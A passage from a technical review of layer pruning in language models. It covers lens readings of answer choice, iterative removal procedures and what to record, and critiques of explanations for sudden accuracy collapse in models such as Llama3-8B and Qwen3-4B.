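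Even with a tuned lens, comparing only the answer letters can mislead in the earliest layers. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026), on fake-news detectors that answer A or B, notes that the lens's top token in middle layers is often an ordinary word. The comparison is then between two tokens that the lens ranks far below the top. If the states for different questions are still similar at this depth, the same letter will score higher every time. The single dominant option in layers 1 to 13 may therefore reflect how the states line up with the output matrix, rather than a preference that later layers have to overcome.

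A change around the middle of the model also appears outside multiple-choice questions. Lad and colleagues took lens readings of ordinary text and found that provisional predictions stay vague until about the midpoint.

### How a chosen option becomes a letter

Large models link the chosen option to its letter with attention heads, the units within an attention part that each look up information separately. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*. In this model, some heads move information from the text of the correct option to the last token. Later "correct letter" heads use this information to find the matching label and raise its logit.

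Smaller versions of the model had trouble with this step. On MMLU, the 7-billion-parameter version scored 26%, about chance, when Lieberum and colleagues marked its answers by letter, but 32% when they marked the text of the options. The largest version scored 68% by letter and 65% by text. A model can therefore have a negative margin for the letters and still have some knowledge of the right option. Letter heads are only a partial explanation, because the explanation worked less well when the researchers replaced the usual labels with random letters.

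In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) compared the lens with a causal test called activation patching. They wrote two versions of the same question, with the correct answer under a different letter in each. While the model processed one version, they replaced the last token's state after a given layer with the corresponding state from the other version. If the answer switched to the other version's letter, the inserted state already determined the choice.

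In Olmo 7B Instruct, a 32-layer model, the causal test identified layer 24 as key to this switch, but the lens readings rose most at layers 26 and 29, two and five layers later. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that the model needs a few layers to turn the encoded choice into higher logits. They averaged only over questions the model answered correctly, but saw similar patterns on HellaSwag, MMLU and a simple task of copying colours from the prompt.

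Attention accounted for most of the widening in the gap between the letters' scores. The feed-forward parts tended to raise all four scores together, which makes the next word more likely to be one of the four letters but leaves the gap between them unchanged.

When the options had unusual labels such as Q, Z, R and X, the lens first showed some probability on A, B, C and D, which weren't in the prompt. It switched to the correct labels only at layer 29, and patching also identified layer 29, instead of layer 24, as the decisive layer. The questions were the same, so the delay must come from the labels rather than from working out the answer. In Aravindan and Kejriwal's tests, however, Roman numerals left the jump at the same layer in Qwen and Llama but made it less distinct.

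### The choice before the last token

The first sign of an answer may appear at a token before the last one. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained simple classifiers on the states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B at several positions in ARC-Easy questions. In intermediate layers, the classifiers could identify the winning option at the line break after the last option, before the model reached the word "Answer". At the answer position, they could identify it reliably only in later layers.

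Wong and colleagues shuffled the labels and kept the option texts in the same order to test whether the early signal represented a letter or an option. At the line break, the classifiers could still predict the position of the winning option but no longer its letter. Near the answer, they could predict the letter but not the position. The researchers conclude that the models choose an option first and attach the letter later.

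The causal evidence is weaker for the first step. At the line break, replacing the part of the state that the classifiers used had almost no effect on the answer, but doing so at the opening bracket just before the letter had a large effect. A classifier can detect information that the model doesn't use in that form, and the model may have stored the choice in more than one place. The study covers only two fairly small models and one prompt format.

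Together, these experiments make the transition point a rough upper limit on the depth at which a model chooses its answer. They give weaker evidence for a lower limit, and none tested the same combination of models and questions as Shi and colleagues. Repeating their measurement with unusual labels would show how much of the transition depends on writing the letter. Activation patching at the last token would show how many layers after the choice the lens detects it.

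The distinction matters for pruning because removing a layer removes it at every token position, while the margin is measured only at the last one. Removing a Silent Phase layer could leave the margin negative by disrupting the comparison of options, the transfer of the result to the last token, or the link between the option and its letter.

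## Running the removal and recording each step

Once a researcher has chosen the score, the questions and the measurements, removing the layers is a short loop. It is harder to set the rules beforehand and record enough at each step for someone else to interpret the result.

### The procedure

The researcher settles these points before removing anything:

- the exact version of the model, the prompt and the rule for marking answers
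- the unit to remove, either a whole layer or one of its two parts
- the score, and the calibration questions on which to compute it
- a separate set of test questions, which play no part in choosing layers
- a rule for breaking ties and a rule for stopping

The removal then follows the iterative loop described earlier, with measurements to record at each step:

1. Run the intact model on the test questions. Record its accuracy, the decision margin after every layer, and the option frequencies.
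2. Score every layer that the model still has on the calibration questions, and save all the scores.
3. Remove the lowest-scoring layer and leave the weights of the others unchanged.
4. Run the shortened model on the test questions and record the same three measures.
5. Go back to step 2 unless the stopping rule applies.

The stopping rule has to allow for luck, because a model that guesses on 1,000 four-option questions will score between about 22% and 28% in 95% of cases. A researcher could stop once accuracy has stayed in that range for three removals in a row. Stopping the first time it falls there would be too early, because accuracy can recover, for example when the next removal takes out a layer that had been cancelling the output of one already removed.

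The calibration set can be too small even when the score is sound. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* reports a search through all possible combinations of layer groups, using perplexity on 16 short text sequences. The best combination on those sequences was also the best on new text in only 13 of 17 settings. With 64 sequences, the same combination was best on both every time in the two models the researchers checked.

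Bugs in the code can also look like findings. In Gemma 3 models, some layers attend to the whole text and others only to recent tokens. The same researchers found that their code gave removed or moved Gemma layers the wrong type, and they re-ran the affected experiments. If code assigns the type by position, removing one layer can change how every later layer works, and the researcher would attribute the damage to the missing layer. One check is to compare each remaining layer's settings with its settings in the intact model.

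### Whole layers or their two parts

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *FINERCUT*, treat the attention part and the feed-forward part of each layer as separate units. The two parts act one after the other:

a_l = h_(l-1) + Attn_l(h_(l-1))

h_l = a_l + FFN_l(a_l)

Skipping the attention part gives a_l = h_(l-1). Tokens then get no new information from earlier tokens in that layer, but the feed-forward part still processes each token's vector. Skipping the feed-forward part gives h_l = a_l.

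Their algorithm is the same loop with twice as many candidates. It skips each remaining part in turn, compares the model's output with that of the intact model on ten passages of Wikipedia text, and removes the part whose absence changes the output least. Llama3-8B has 64 parts, so removing 16 of them would take 904 tests. To save time, Zhang and colleagues consider only the last 60% of the parts unless they want to remove more than 40% of the total. This leaves 38 candidates and reduces the search to 488 tests.

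The pruning removed mostly attention parts at first. After losing a quarter of its parts, 13 attention and three feed-forward, Llama3-8B had an average accuracy 11.6% lower than the intact model's. Removing nine more parts, one attention and eight feed-forward, increased the loss to 33.2%. Llama3-70B lost 34 of its 80 attention parts and six feed-forward parts, and its accuracy dropped by only 1.9%. In one stretch of the pruned 70B model, more than 20 feed-forward parts follow a single attention part. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these feed-forward parts work together to process the information from that attention part. In Mixtral-8x7B, which has several feed-forward networks in each layer and uses only some of them at a time, the removals were more evenly divided between attention and feed-forward parts.

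The shortened Llama3-8B had no attention in layers 18 to 28, yet it scored 62.8% on MMLU, compared with 66.2% for the intact model. For MMLU, attention in the other layers is therefore enough to bring nearly all the needed information to the last token. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell much further, from 53.1% to 38.2%, so this doesn't hold for every question set and marking rule.

These results are better evidence about the two kinds of part than about depth. The search could only remove parts from the last 60% of the model, which in Llama3-8B begins at about layer 13, and the earliest part it removed was the attention part of that layer. Because it couldn't remove anything much earlier, it can't show that early attention is more necessary than late attention.

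The unit removed also affects what a percentage means. Removing a quarter of the parts from Llama3-70B removed only 13% of its parameters and 20% of its computation, because attention parts have fewer parameters than feed-forward parts. Removing a quarter of the whole layers would cut much more.

In Zhang and colleagues' tests on Llama3-70B, removing attention and feed-forward parts separately preserved accuracy better than removing whole layers. But separate removal can leave a model in which the attention part of one layer feeds the feed-forward part of the next, as happened with layers 22 and 23 of Mixtral, and then it is unclear what "the margin after layer 22" refers to. A practical compromise is to remove whole layers in the main run and test the parts separately only where accuracy falls. The researcher goes back to the last model that worked and removes only the attention part of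 the next layer, then only its feed-forward part. This takes two more tests and can show whether one part caused the drop.

### The removal sequences of three models

Shi and colleagues used block influence to choose which whole layers to remove, and for ARC-Challenge they list the layers missing at every pruned size. They number layers from 0, so layer 24 is the 25th layer. Llama3-8B and Llama2-7B have 32 layers, and Qwen3-4B has 36.

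| Model | First removals, in order | Set after the change | Later removals, in order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 24, 23, 22, 21, 19, 20, 18 | 24, 23, 25, 26, 27, 28, 22, 21 | 19, 20, 18, 17, 10, 2, 11, 9 |
| Llama2-7B | 25, 24, 23, 21, 20, 26, 19, 22 | 25, 24, 23, 26, 21, 20, 27, 28, 29 | 19, 22, 14, 12, 10, 16, 15 |
| Qwen3-4B | 32, 31, 30, 2, 29, 26, 1, 28, 27, 25, 24, 20, 19, 7, 18, 8, 17, 21, 22, 23 | No change | None |

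In Llama3-8B, the first removals start at layer 24 and move down. Re-scoring may explain the direction, because removing a layer tends to raise the block influence of later layers but not of earlier ones. After layer 24 is removed, the layers below it are therefore more likely than those above it to have the lowest score.

When the number of missing layers reaches eight, layers 18, 19 and 20 return to the model and layers 25 to 28 are removed instead. The next three steps remove layers 19, 20 and 18 again, which leaves a continuous gap from 18 to 28. Layer 17 is the twelfth to go, bringing the share of missing layers to 37.5%. Layers 10, 2, 11 and 9 follow, leaving half the model, which consists of layers 0, 1, 3 to 8, 12 to 16 and 29 to 31.

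Llama2-7B has a similar break at nine removals, where layers 19 and 22 return to the model and layers 27, 28 and 29 are removed. In Qwen3-4B, no removed layer returns.

Shi and colleagues say that removal commonly starts in the Decisive Phase, the layers after the transition point, and reaches the Silent Phase later. The two Llama models mostly fit this pattern, although their last few layers are never removed. Qwen3-4B fits it less well. Its transition point is layer 30, but layer 2 was the fourth layer removed, and layers 33 to 35 were never removed. Shi and colleagues still class the model as not collapsed on ARC-Easy after these four removals, so removing a layer from the Silent Phase does not always cause a collapse.

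Shi and colleagues number layers from 0 in their removal lists, but elsewhere they call the last layer of a 16-layer model "Layer 16", which means counting from 1. If they also counted the transition points from 1, the transition at layer 18 in Llama3-8B is layer 17 in the removal list, and the twelfth removal took out the transition layer itself rather than the layer before it.

### Restarting after a sharp drop

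The breaks in the two Llama lists come from the restart rule introduced earlier, which Shi and colleagues call SKIP-Prun. When one removal lowers calibration accuracy by more than a threshold τ, their pseudocode replaces the current set of removed layers with a new set of the same size, chosen all at once from the intact model.

The main text instead describes this as a restart from the best pruned model found so far. The Llama3-8B lists fit the pseudocode better, since the list of eight removed layers doesn't include all seven from the previous list. Shi and colleagues don't report a value for τ, so another researcher could follow the same rule and restart at a different point.

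After a restart, a larger set of missing layers may not contain the smaller set before it, so a change between two steps can come from several layers at once. The list also omits the removal that triggered the restart. That removal is perhaps the most useful result of the run for a diagnostic study, because accuracy dropped sharply after a change to only one layer.

In the list of removed layers, a restart can also look like one more ordinary removal if the layers chosen all at once include every layer already removed. The nested list for Qwen3-4B therefore doesn't rule out a restart.

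The threshold applies to single steps, so a slow decline never triggers it. With τ at 10 points, a model could lose 9 points at each of five removals and fall from 80% to 35% without a restart. The pseudocode also doesn't check that the replacement is better than the set it replaces. If the replacement's accuracy has collapsed too, later steps start from that low accuracy, which can hardly fall by another 10 points.

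Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) use a simpler version in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*. At each step, they remove the layer whose absence leaves the highest benchmark score. They never put a layer back, so each set of removed layers contains the previous one. In one experiment, they used GSM8K training problems to choose which seven of the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to remove. Without fine-tuning, the shortened model solved 2.1% of the test problems, compared with 89.4% for the intact model. Results for the six models in between would show whether accuracy declined steadily or fell at one removal.

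Another option is to finish the greedy removal and then try to correct the result by swapping a removed group of layers with one still in the model, as *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* describes. This search reliably found the best set to remove at 16 of 20 sizes, while plain greedy removal found it at 13. Each swap changes two groups, so its effect is easier to trace than a restart's.

Restarts are still useful for finding out how many layers a model can lose. A researcher who also wants an interpretable record can keep two sequences, one that continues the plain removal past the sharp drop and another, labeled separately, that starts from the replacement set.

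### What to record

The table lists what a reader needs in order to interpret a sequence.

| Record at each step | Use |
|---|---|
| All missing layers by original number, and whether counting starts at 0 or 1 | Comparing the removals with the transition point |
| The layer just removed and any layers put back | Checking whether the sets are nested |
| The scores of all remaining layers | Seeing whether the choice was clear or nearly a tie |
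| Each restart, with the threshold, the rejected removal and its accuracy | Separating the effect of one layer from that of a new set |
| Accuracy on the calibration and test questions, with the number of questions in each | Detecting layers chosen to suit the calibration questions, and judging noise |
| The answer to every test question | Finding which answers changed |
| The decision margin after every remaining layer, and the option frequencies | Following the transition point and any bias towards one option |

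When the score is accuracy, the saved scores also show how accurate the model would have been if a different layer had been removed at each step. If removing the best candidate leaves 352 of 500 answers correct and removing the next best leaves 351, the difference is too small to rank those two layers. If removing the best candidate leaves 352 correct and removing any other leaves fewer than 200, the model depends heavily on all the other remaining layers at that step.

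Saving each answer matters because many answers can change while accuracy stays the same. If a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, and a removal spoils 40 right answers and corrects 40 wrong ones, accuracy is still 70% even though 80 answers changed. The saved answers also allow a fair comparison of two steps, since both models answered the same questions.

The researcher should keep the full text of generated answers. When Shrestha and colleagues removed single layers, the models failed in different ways. Without layer 23, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote many more programs with unmatched parentheses. Without layer 24, Mistral-7B gave valid responses and then kept rambling, so its text became much more repetitive but its task scores didn't drop. A researcher with only the scores would have missed the change in Mistral and could not have identified the kind of error in Qwen.

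### How to read a sequence

A layer's early removal means only that it had the lowest score at that step. The intact model may still use the layer, and another run might remove it later.

The researchers removed layer 18 of Llama3-8B seventh before the restart and eleventh after it. Layers 25 to 28 were still in place after the first seven removals, but all four were in the set of eight. The model's weights and the score stayed the same throughout, so these positions depended on which other layers were missing and on how the researchers chose the set.

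Greedy removal can also take out a layer early that doesn't belong in the best larger set of layers to remove. An exhaustive search in *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* showed that greedy removal missed the best set at seven of 20 set sizes. In three of those cases, greedy removal had taken out a group of layers early that the best set left in place, and exchanging that one group for another would have corrected the mistake.

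A layer that remains at the end isn't necessarily needed. It may have a high block influence without contributing to the answer, or the search may never have considered removing it, as with the early parts of the model in *FINERCUT*.

Results for a given layer number don't transfer between models, even within a family. Layer 2 was the fourth layer removed from Qwen3-4B, but removing layer 2 alone from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct made its text repetitive and sharply reduced task performance. Shrestha and colleagues call such single-layer tests "diagnostic rather than predictive" because the combined effect of several removals may differ from the sum of their separate effects. Removing layers in sequence does test combinations, but the accuracy at each step reflects all the layers removed so far, not just the last one.

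## Recognising a sudden collapse and explaining it

Shi and colleagues report that accuracy in Llama3-8B, Llama2-7B and Qwen3-4B stays fairly stable over the first removals and then falls abruptly. On ARC-Easy, they class both Llama models as working with 4 of 32 layers removed and as collapsed with 12 removed. Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers, is classed as working with 4 removed and as collapsed with 11 removed. They argue that a model can lose layers that come after the transition point, but that removing layers that come before it prevents the decision from forming.

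### Telling a cliff from a gradual loss

In a cliff, one or two removals account for most of the lost accuracy. For example, a model whose accuracy falls from 80% to 79%, 77%, 42% and then 27% loses 35 of the 53 points at the third removal. In a steady decline over the same range, such as 80% to 67%, 54%, 40% and then 27%, each removal loses about 13 points. Before calling a large drop a cliff, a researcher should repeat the test on new questions and check that only one layer changed at that step, since a restart changes several at once.

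Even a real cliff in accuracy could come from gradual damage inside the model. Suppose the right option's logit is higher than the other three by s on average, and all four logits vary at random with a standard deviation of 1. Each layer removal lowers s by 1.

| Lead s | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% | 96% | 82% | 55% | 25% |

The first removal lowers accuracy by less than 4 points and the last lowers it by 30, although both reduce the lead by the same amount. Accuracy changes little at first because the right option still wins most of the time. The decision margin at the last layer shows the damage sooner. Shi and colleagues report that this margin kept falling as they removed layers from Llama3-8B and Qwen3-4B, until it became negative and stayed negative. Steady damage that eventually changes the answers would also produce this pattern.

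A completely collapsed model can still score 62% on a two-option test. In a comparison of fine-tuned pruned models by Shi and colleagues, two models made with other pruning methods both scored 62.17% on BoolQ and another scored 37.83%. These figures add up to 100%, which suggests that each model gave the same answer to every question, "yes" in two cases and "no" in the third. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* leaves BoolQ out of its averages because pruning shifts the balance between yes and no answers. The researchers found that this shift could move BoolQ accuracy by 20 points or more independently of the other tasks.

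Two models that score at chance can also have failed in different ways. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* gives an example from Qwen3-14B, where removing different sets of 10 of the 40 layers left models that all scored between 23% and 26% on MMLU. One model had largely lost the answer format: it gave the four answer letters a combined probability of only 6% and answered A to 80% of the questions. The others gave the letters a combined probability of at least 80% and spread their answers more widely. They had kept the format but could no longer choose correctly.

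A pruned model can appear to collapse on one test and still do fairly well on another. When 12 layers chosen by block influence were removed from Llama-3.1-8B and replaced with a fitted linear map, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 38.2% on ARC-Easy, but only from 68.4% to 58.4% on MMLU. The model kept about a quarter of its above-chance accuracy on ARC-Easy and about three quarters on MMLU, so how many layers can be removed before a collapse depends on the questions and perhaps on how the answers are marked.

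The collapse also depends on which layers are removed. *Locality-Aware Redundancy Pruning for LLM Depth Compression* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared several pruning methods without any repair or fine-tuning. The table gives the average perplexity of the pruned Llama-3.1-8B on three text collections. The intact model's average is 8.5.

| Method | 7 layers removed | 9 layers removed |
|---|---|---|
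| ShortGPT | 67 | over 2,000 |
| LLM-Streamline | over 2,000 | 183 |
| LoRP | 42 | 152 |

With ShortGPT, perplexity rises sharply between seven and nine removals. With LLM-Streamline, which removes neighbouring layers as a block, it falls, because the block of nine doesn't have to include the block of seven. LoRP, the method Yun and colleagues propose, groups layers with similar states and spreads the removals over the groups, and its perplexity rises but doesn't exceed 2,000. In OLMo-3-7B, however, perplexity with ShortGPT rises only from 30 to 48 between seven and nine removals. Perplexity measures text prediction, so these results don't show where question answering collapses, but they do show that a collapse after nine removals can depend on which nine layers are removed.

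### The Silent Phase explanation

According to Shi and colleagues, a collapse develops in two stages. Iterative pruning first removes mostly layers from the Decisive Phase. The margin shrinks but still turns positive before the last layer, so the model keeps picking the right option. Once pruning reaches the Silent Phase, too few layers are left to prepare the decision. The margin then stays negative at every remaining layer, as if the transition point had moved beyond the end of the model.

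The option frequencies show a similar pattern. After light pruning, the model's choices depart from the distribution of correct answers in some of the remaining layers but match it again by the last one. With half the layers removed, the model's early bias towards one option persists to the output.

At the last layer, the lens gives the model's actual output logits. A model that guesses among four options almost always has a negative average margin there, and in the example above, the margin reaches zero when accuracy is still about 50%. A negative final margin in a collapsed model therefore just restates its low accuracy. The claim about which removals cause the collapse is the part of the explanation that could be wrong.

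*Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* offers some independent support for that claim. The researchers removed layers from Llama-3.1-8B by several methods, always with linear repair, and tested the model on MMLU. The figures are percentages.

| Layers chosen by | 8 removed | 12 removed |
|---|---|---|
| Block influence | 67.1 | 58.4 |
| Perplexity | 28.4 | 23.5 |
| Perplexity after repair | 27.0 | 24.0 |
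| MMLU questions | 67.6 | 62.3 |

Pruning by block influence removed deep layers, and with eight removed, the model scored only 1.3 points below the intact one. Pruning by perplexity removed middle layers that matter little for predicting text, and accuracy fell nearly to chance after eight removals. When the researchers used MMLU questions to choose layers, they again removed deep ones. MMLU evidently depends more on middle layers than on late ones, as Shi and colleagues would expect.

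The same table is evidence against a fixed limit on depth. Shi and colleagues class Llama3-8B as collapsed after twelve removals, but the closely related Llama-3.1-8B still answered 62.3% of MMLU questions correctly with twelve layers removed. The repair and the different questions may explain some of this difference, so the comparison can't show how many layers the unrepaired model needs.

### What the remaining states resemble

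Shi and colleagues also compared the states of pruned and intact models using centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of whether two sets of states arrange the same inputs in similar ways. In the common linear version, X and Y are matrices with one row per question. After subtracting each column's average,

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result is 1 if the two sets differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, and close to 0 if they have little in common. The two models can therefore use different coordinates and still receive a high score.

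On 500 ARC-Challenge questions, they compared the hidden states of the intact Llama3-8B with those of a version with half its layers removed. When they averaged the states over each question's tokens, the pruned model's last layer was most similar to layer 24 of the intact model. When they used only the answer token, where the model predicts the option, it was most similar to layer 9. They conclude that the pruned model keeps the meaning of the question but doesn't get past an early stage of choosing an answer.

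Both results come from the same pruned model, so the difference between them is informative, but its interpretation is less certain. Averaged states carry a lot of information about a question's topic and wording, and this information can stay similar in a model that no longer chooses correctly. A best match at layer 9 means the state is more like the one at layer 9 than the one at any other layer, but it could be unlike all of them. The pruned model's answer token had passed through 16 layers, including the original layers 29 to 31, so its state may be one that never occurs in the intact model.

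High CKA similarity doesn't guarantee good answers, even at the answer token. For Llama2-7B on HellaSwag, the pruned model's states closely matched those of late layers in the intact model, but both models answered at random. CKA is also unaffected by rotation. If every state were rotated in the same way, CKA between the original and rotated states would be 1, but the output matrix would produce different logits.

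A comparison at 50% pruning comes long after the collapse. Repeating the measurement on the last model that works and the first that doesn't would show whether the answer token's best match moves to an earlier layer at that step. If it had already been moving that way before the collapse, the states would be consistent with the gradual loss in the example above.

### Removing layers near the transition

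Shi and colleagues removed one or two layers from the otherwise intact Llama3-8B to test which layers the decision needs. They describe layer 17 as late in the Silent Phase and layer 19 as early in the Decisive Phase. The table shows percent accuracy for some of the removals.

| Questions | Options | Without 16 | Without 17 | Without 19 | Without 17 and 18 | Without 18 and 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
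| ARC-Challenge | 4 | 82.8 | 72.3 | 82.7 | 55.0 | 65.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 4 | 92.8 | 84.7 | 93.1 | 68.0 | 80.4 |
| HellaSwag | 4 | 68.5 | 47.4 | 71.9 | 37.6 | 51.0 |
| MMLU | 4 | 64.4 | 57.0 | 64.7 | 41.4 | 54.5 |
| PIQA | 2 | 80.3 | 80.6 | 79.9 | 77.1 | 79.5 |
| WinoGrande | 2 | 57.2 | 58.1 | 58.1 | 57.5 | 57.2 |
| BoolQ | 2 | 77.9 | 81.2 | 81.0 | 78.0 | 77.8 |
| Mean | | 74.8 | 68.7 | 75.9 | 59.2 | 66.6 |

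Average accuracy is seven points lower after removing layer 17 than after removing layer 19, and removing layers 17 and 18 together lowers it the most. These results fit the idea of a bottleneck around layer 18, but they are weaker evidence for the phases themselves. Layer 16 also belongs to the Silent Phase, yet removing it lowers accuracy only about one point more than removing layer 19 does. Removing layers 18 and 19 together, which are at or just after the transition, lowers accuracy more than removing layer 17 alone. Layer 17 seems to be unusually important for some reason other than its phase.

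The losses are limited to the four-option questions. The average on those is 12.8 points lower without layer 17 than without layer 19, while the average on the two-option questions is 0.3 points higher. The WinoGrande score could not have fallen much, since it was below 60% throughout, but the PIQA and BoolQ scores could have.

Having fewer options makes accuracy less sensitive to damage, but not by this much. In the example with random logits, lowering the lead from 2 to 1 reduces accuracy by 27 points with four options and 16 with two. Layer 17 may instead help with something specific to the four-option tests, such as matching the chosen option to one of four labels, or PIQA and BoolQ may not need the computation it performs. A researcher could reduce each ARC-Challenge question to the right answer and one wrong one, then remove layer 17 again. If accuracy stayed high, the number of options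 would be the better explanation.

Removing layers 17 and 18 pushed the average margin on ARC-Challenge below zero, but the model still answered 55% of the questions correctly, more than twice the 25% expected from guessing. Shi and colleagues describe the removal as destroying the decision mechanism, but the model must still have been able to choose between options on many questions. It came closer to collapse on HellaSwag, where it answered 37.6% correctly.

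The noise experiment described earlier adds little to this. Early layers were more sensitive on ARC-Easy and HellaSwag as well, but the same objection applies.

### The correlation between transition and collapse

Shi and colleagues report that the later a model's transition layer, the smaller the share of layers it can lose before collapsing (correlation −0.96, p < 0.001). They calculated this over pairs of a model and a question set but do not state how many pairs.

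The study has nine pairs of models and main question sets, three of each. Llama2-7B has no transition on HellaSwag, so at most eight of those pairs are usable, although some of the four additional question sets may have added more. A correlation of −0.96 needs at least seven independent points to reach p < 0.001. Pairs that share a model aren't independent, because they share its weights and much of its removal sequence. With only three independent points, the same correlation would have a p-value of about 0.18.

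The three models may provide fewer than three independent data points. The transition comes at layers 18 and 19 in the two Llama models and at layer 30 in Qwen3-4B, so the correlation mostly compares Llama with Qwen. Any other difference between the two families could explain it equally well. Gromov and colleagues did not measure a transition point, but they also found that Qwen models collapsed after far fewer removals than Llama-2 models. They report that larger and deeper models generally tolerate more pruning, and Qwen3-4B is the smallest of the three models that Shi and colleagues tested, although it has the most layers.

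The correlation should run in this direction even without a Silent Phase, because when layers are removed from the top down, a late transition and an early collapse are the same measurement. A lens reading is the output of the model cut off at that layer, so a transition at layer 18 means by definition that Llama3-8B can lose its last 14 layers (44%) and keep a positive margin. Qwen3-4B, with its transition at layer 30, can lose only its last six (17%).

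Iterative pruning makes the relation less automatic, because it usually keeps the last few layers and removes the ones before them. In the Llama models, for example, the collapse came by the twelfth removal, before the 14 removals that the transition point would allow. So the correlation does contain some information, but much of the agreement may arise because the removals are concentrated in late layers.

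A better test would change where the transition occurs within one model. In the experiment by Wiegreffe and colleagues, replacing the labels A to D with unusual letters moved the decisive layer in Olmo 7B Instruct from 24 to 29, with the same questions and weights. If a later transition makes a model more fragile, Olmo should collapse after fewer layer removals with the unusual labels than with A to D. Testing more model families would also help. Granite-3.3-2B, whose choice of letter appeared at layer 32 of 40 in Aravindan and Kejriwal's study, should collapse early if the explanation is right.

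### The timing of the collapse and the limits of fine-tuning

The timing of the collapse in the two Llama models fits what Shi and colleagues propose. The twelfth layer removed was layer 17 in Llama3-8B and layer 14 in Llama2-7B. In each model, it was the first removed layer located clearly before the transition point, and Shi and colleagues present the versions missing twelve layers as collapsed.

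By then, however, both models had also lost eleven later layers, so removing any twelfth layer might have caused a collapse. To test this, a researcher could take Llama3-8B with eleven layers missing and remove layer 30 instead of layer 17. If the model still collapsed, the number of layers removed would explain the collapse, but if it didn't, the phase of the removed layer would matter.

The explanation fits Qwen3-4B less well. Shi and colleagues write that collapse follows as soon as pruning reaches the Silent Phase, but this model did not collapse when it lost layer 2 early in pruning. Its collapsed version was missing eleven layers, seven or eight of them from the Silent Phase, depending on whether the numbering starts at 0 or 1. These results still fit a weaker claim, that a model can lose some early layers as long as enough later ones remain.

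Shi and colleagues then fine-tuned pruned versions of Llama3-8B for three epochs to see whether training could restore the decision. With 4, 7 and 10 layers removed, the fine-tuned models averaged 83.8%, 83.5% and 84.6% over seven question sets, so there was no sign of a decline with up to 31% of the layers removed. With 12 layers removed (37.5%), fine-tuning partly restored the transition. With 13 and 14 removed (40.6% and 43.8%), it raised the margin, but not above zero.

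They conclude that training can improve the remaining computation but cannot replace the missing depth. However, the thirteenth removal took out layer 10 and the fourteenth took out layer 2, so the failure may come from losing those particular layers. Three epochs are also too few to show what longer training could achieve. Fine-tuning a version that has lost 14 layers but still has layers 2 and 10 would show whether the limit depends on how many layers are removed or on which ones.

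### A few layers the model cannot lose

Some collapses happen because the model has lost a layer on which everything else depends, and we don't need a theory of phases to explain them. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* calls such layers "cornerstone layers". The researchers removed individual attention and feed-forward parts and tested the models on six question sets. The next table shows the average drop in accuracy.

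| Model | Cornerstone parts | Drop without one of them | Drop without another part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | Attention 0, feed-forward 0 and 1 | 29.3% | 1.6% |
| Llama3-70B | Attention 0, feed-forward 0 and 3 | 36.7% | 0.9% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | Attention 0, feed-forward 0 and 1 | 23.5% | 1.3% |

In the two Llama models, removing one cornerstone part often reduced accuracy to chance. Mixtral stayed above chance on five of the six sets. The researchers suggest that these parts turn the initial token vectors into the form that all later layers use. *Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* reports a similar pattern in groups of two layers. Removing a single critical group more than doubled perplexity. These groups were usually the first in the model, and they made up 3 of 16 groups in Llama-3.1-8B and 4 of 14 in Qwen3-1.7B.

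Cornerstone layers cannot explain the collapse of Llama3-8B, because Shi and colleagues never removed layers 0 or 1 from it. They may well matter in Qwen3-4B, which lost layer 2 at the fourth removal and layer 1 at the seventh. That model still worked after four removals and had collapsed by the eleventh, so the loss of layer 1 could have contributed. Restoring layer 1 to the collapsed model and removing a late layer instead would show how much of the collapse came from losing layer 1.

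### Layers that receive unfamiliar states

Another possibility is that the remaining layers still have the ability to choose an answer but receive states they can't process properly. *Ghosted Layers* (2026) attributes lost accuracy to this mismatch at the edge of each gap left by removed layers. Removing more layers makes the mismatch larger or creates it in more places.

On this account, a suitable correction at the gap should restore accuracy without any new computation of the answer. The repaired Llama-3.1-8B gives a hint of this. With twelve layers missing, it scored 58.4% or 62.3% on MMLU using a linear map and its remaining original layers. A linear map can shift, stretch or mix the numbers in a state, but it cannot perform the nonlinear steps of the twelve missing layers. However, the researchers do not report MMLU accuracy without the repair, so the map's contribution is unknown.

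The researchers' other experiments suggest that unfamiliar states aren't the whole problem. Removing neighbouring groups of layers together caused extra damage. To test whether this came from an average shift in the states, the researchers replaced each removed group with its average update. The next layer then received states with the right average but without the part of the update that depends on the text. The extra damage remained, and they attribute it to lost computation. The test measured perplexity and corrected only the average, so a more detailed mismatch could still contribute to wrong answers.

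The collapsed Llama3-8B would be a good model for a direct test because its twelve missing layers, 17 to 28, form a single gap. A researcher could use the intact model to fit a linear map from the states before this gap to the states after it, put the map in the pruned model, and measure the decision margin again. If the margin turned positive in layers 29 to 31, the remaining layers would have been able to produce the decision all along. The researcher would still have to rule out that the map had simply learned to predict the answer, for example by fitting it on ordinary text with no questions.

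### Losing the activations that steady attention

A few numbers in a model's states are far larger than the rest, and losing them can destroy its performance at once. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) defines "massive activations" as values above 100 that are also at least about 1,000 times the median. In Llama2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 numbers in the state of a short text met this definition. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. They appeared at two fixed positions in the vector, on the first token and on the first full stop or line break, and their values hardly varied with the text.

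When Sun and colleagues set these four numbers to zero at the layer where they first appear, average accuracy on five question sets fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting the same number of ordinary activations to zero had no effect. Replacing the four massive activations with their averages left accuracy at 68.94%, so the model needs them as constants, not as information about the text.

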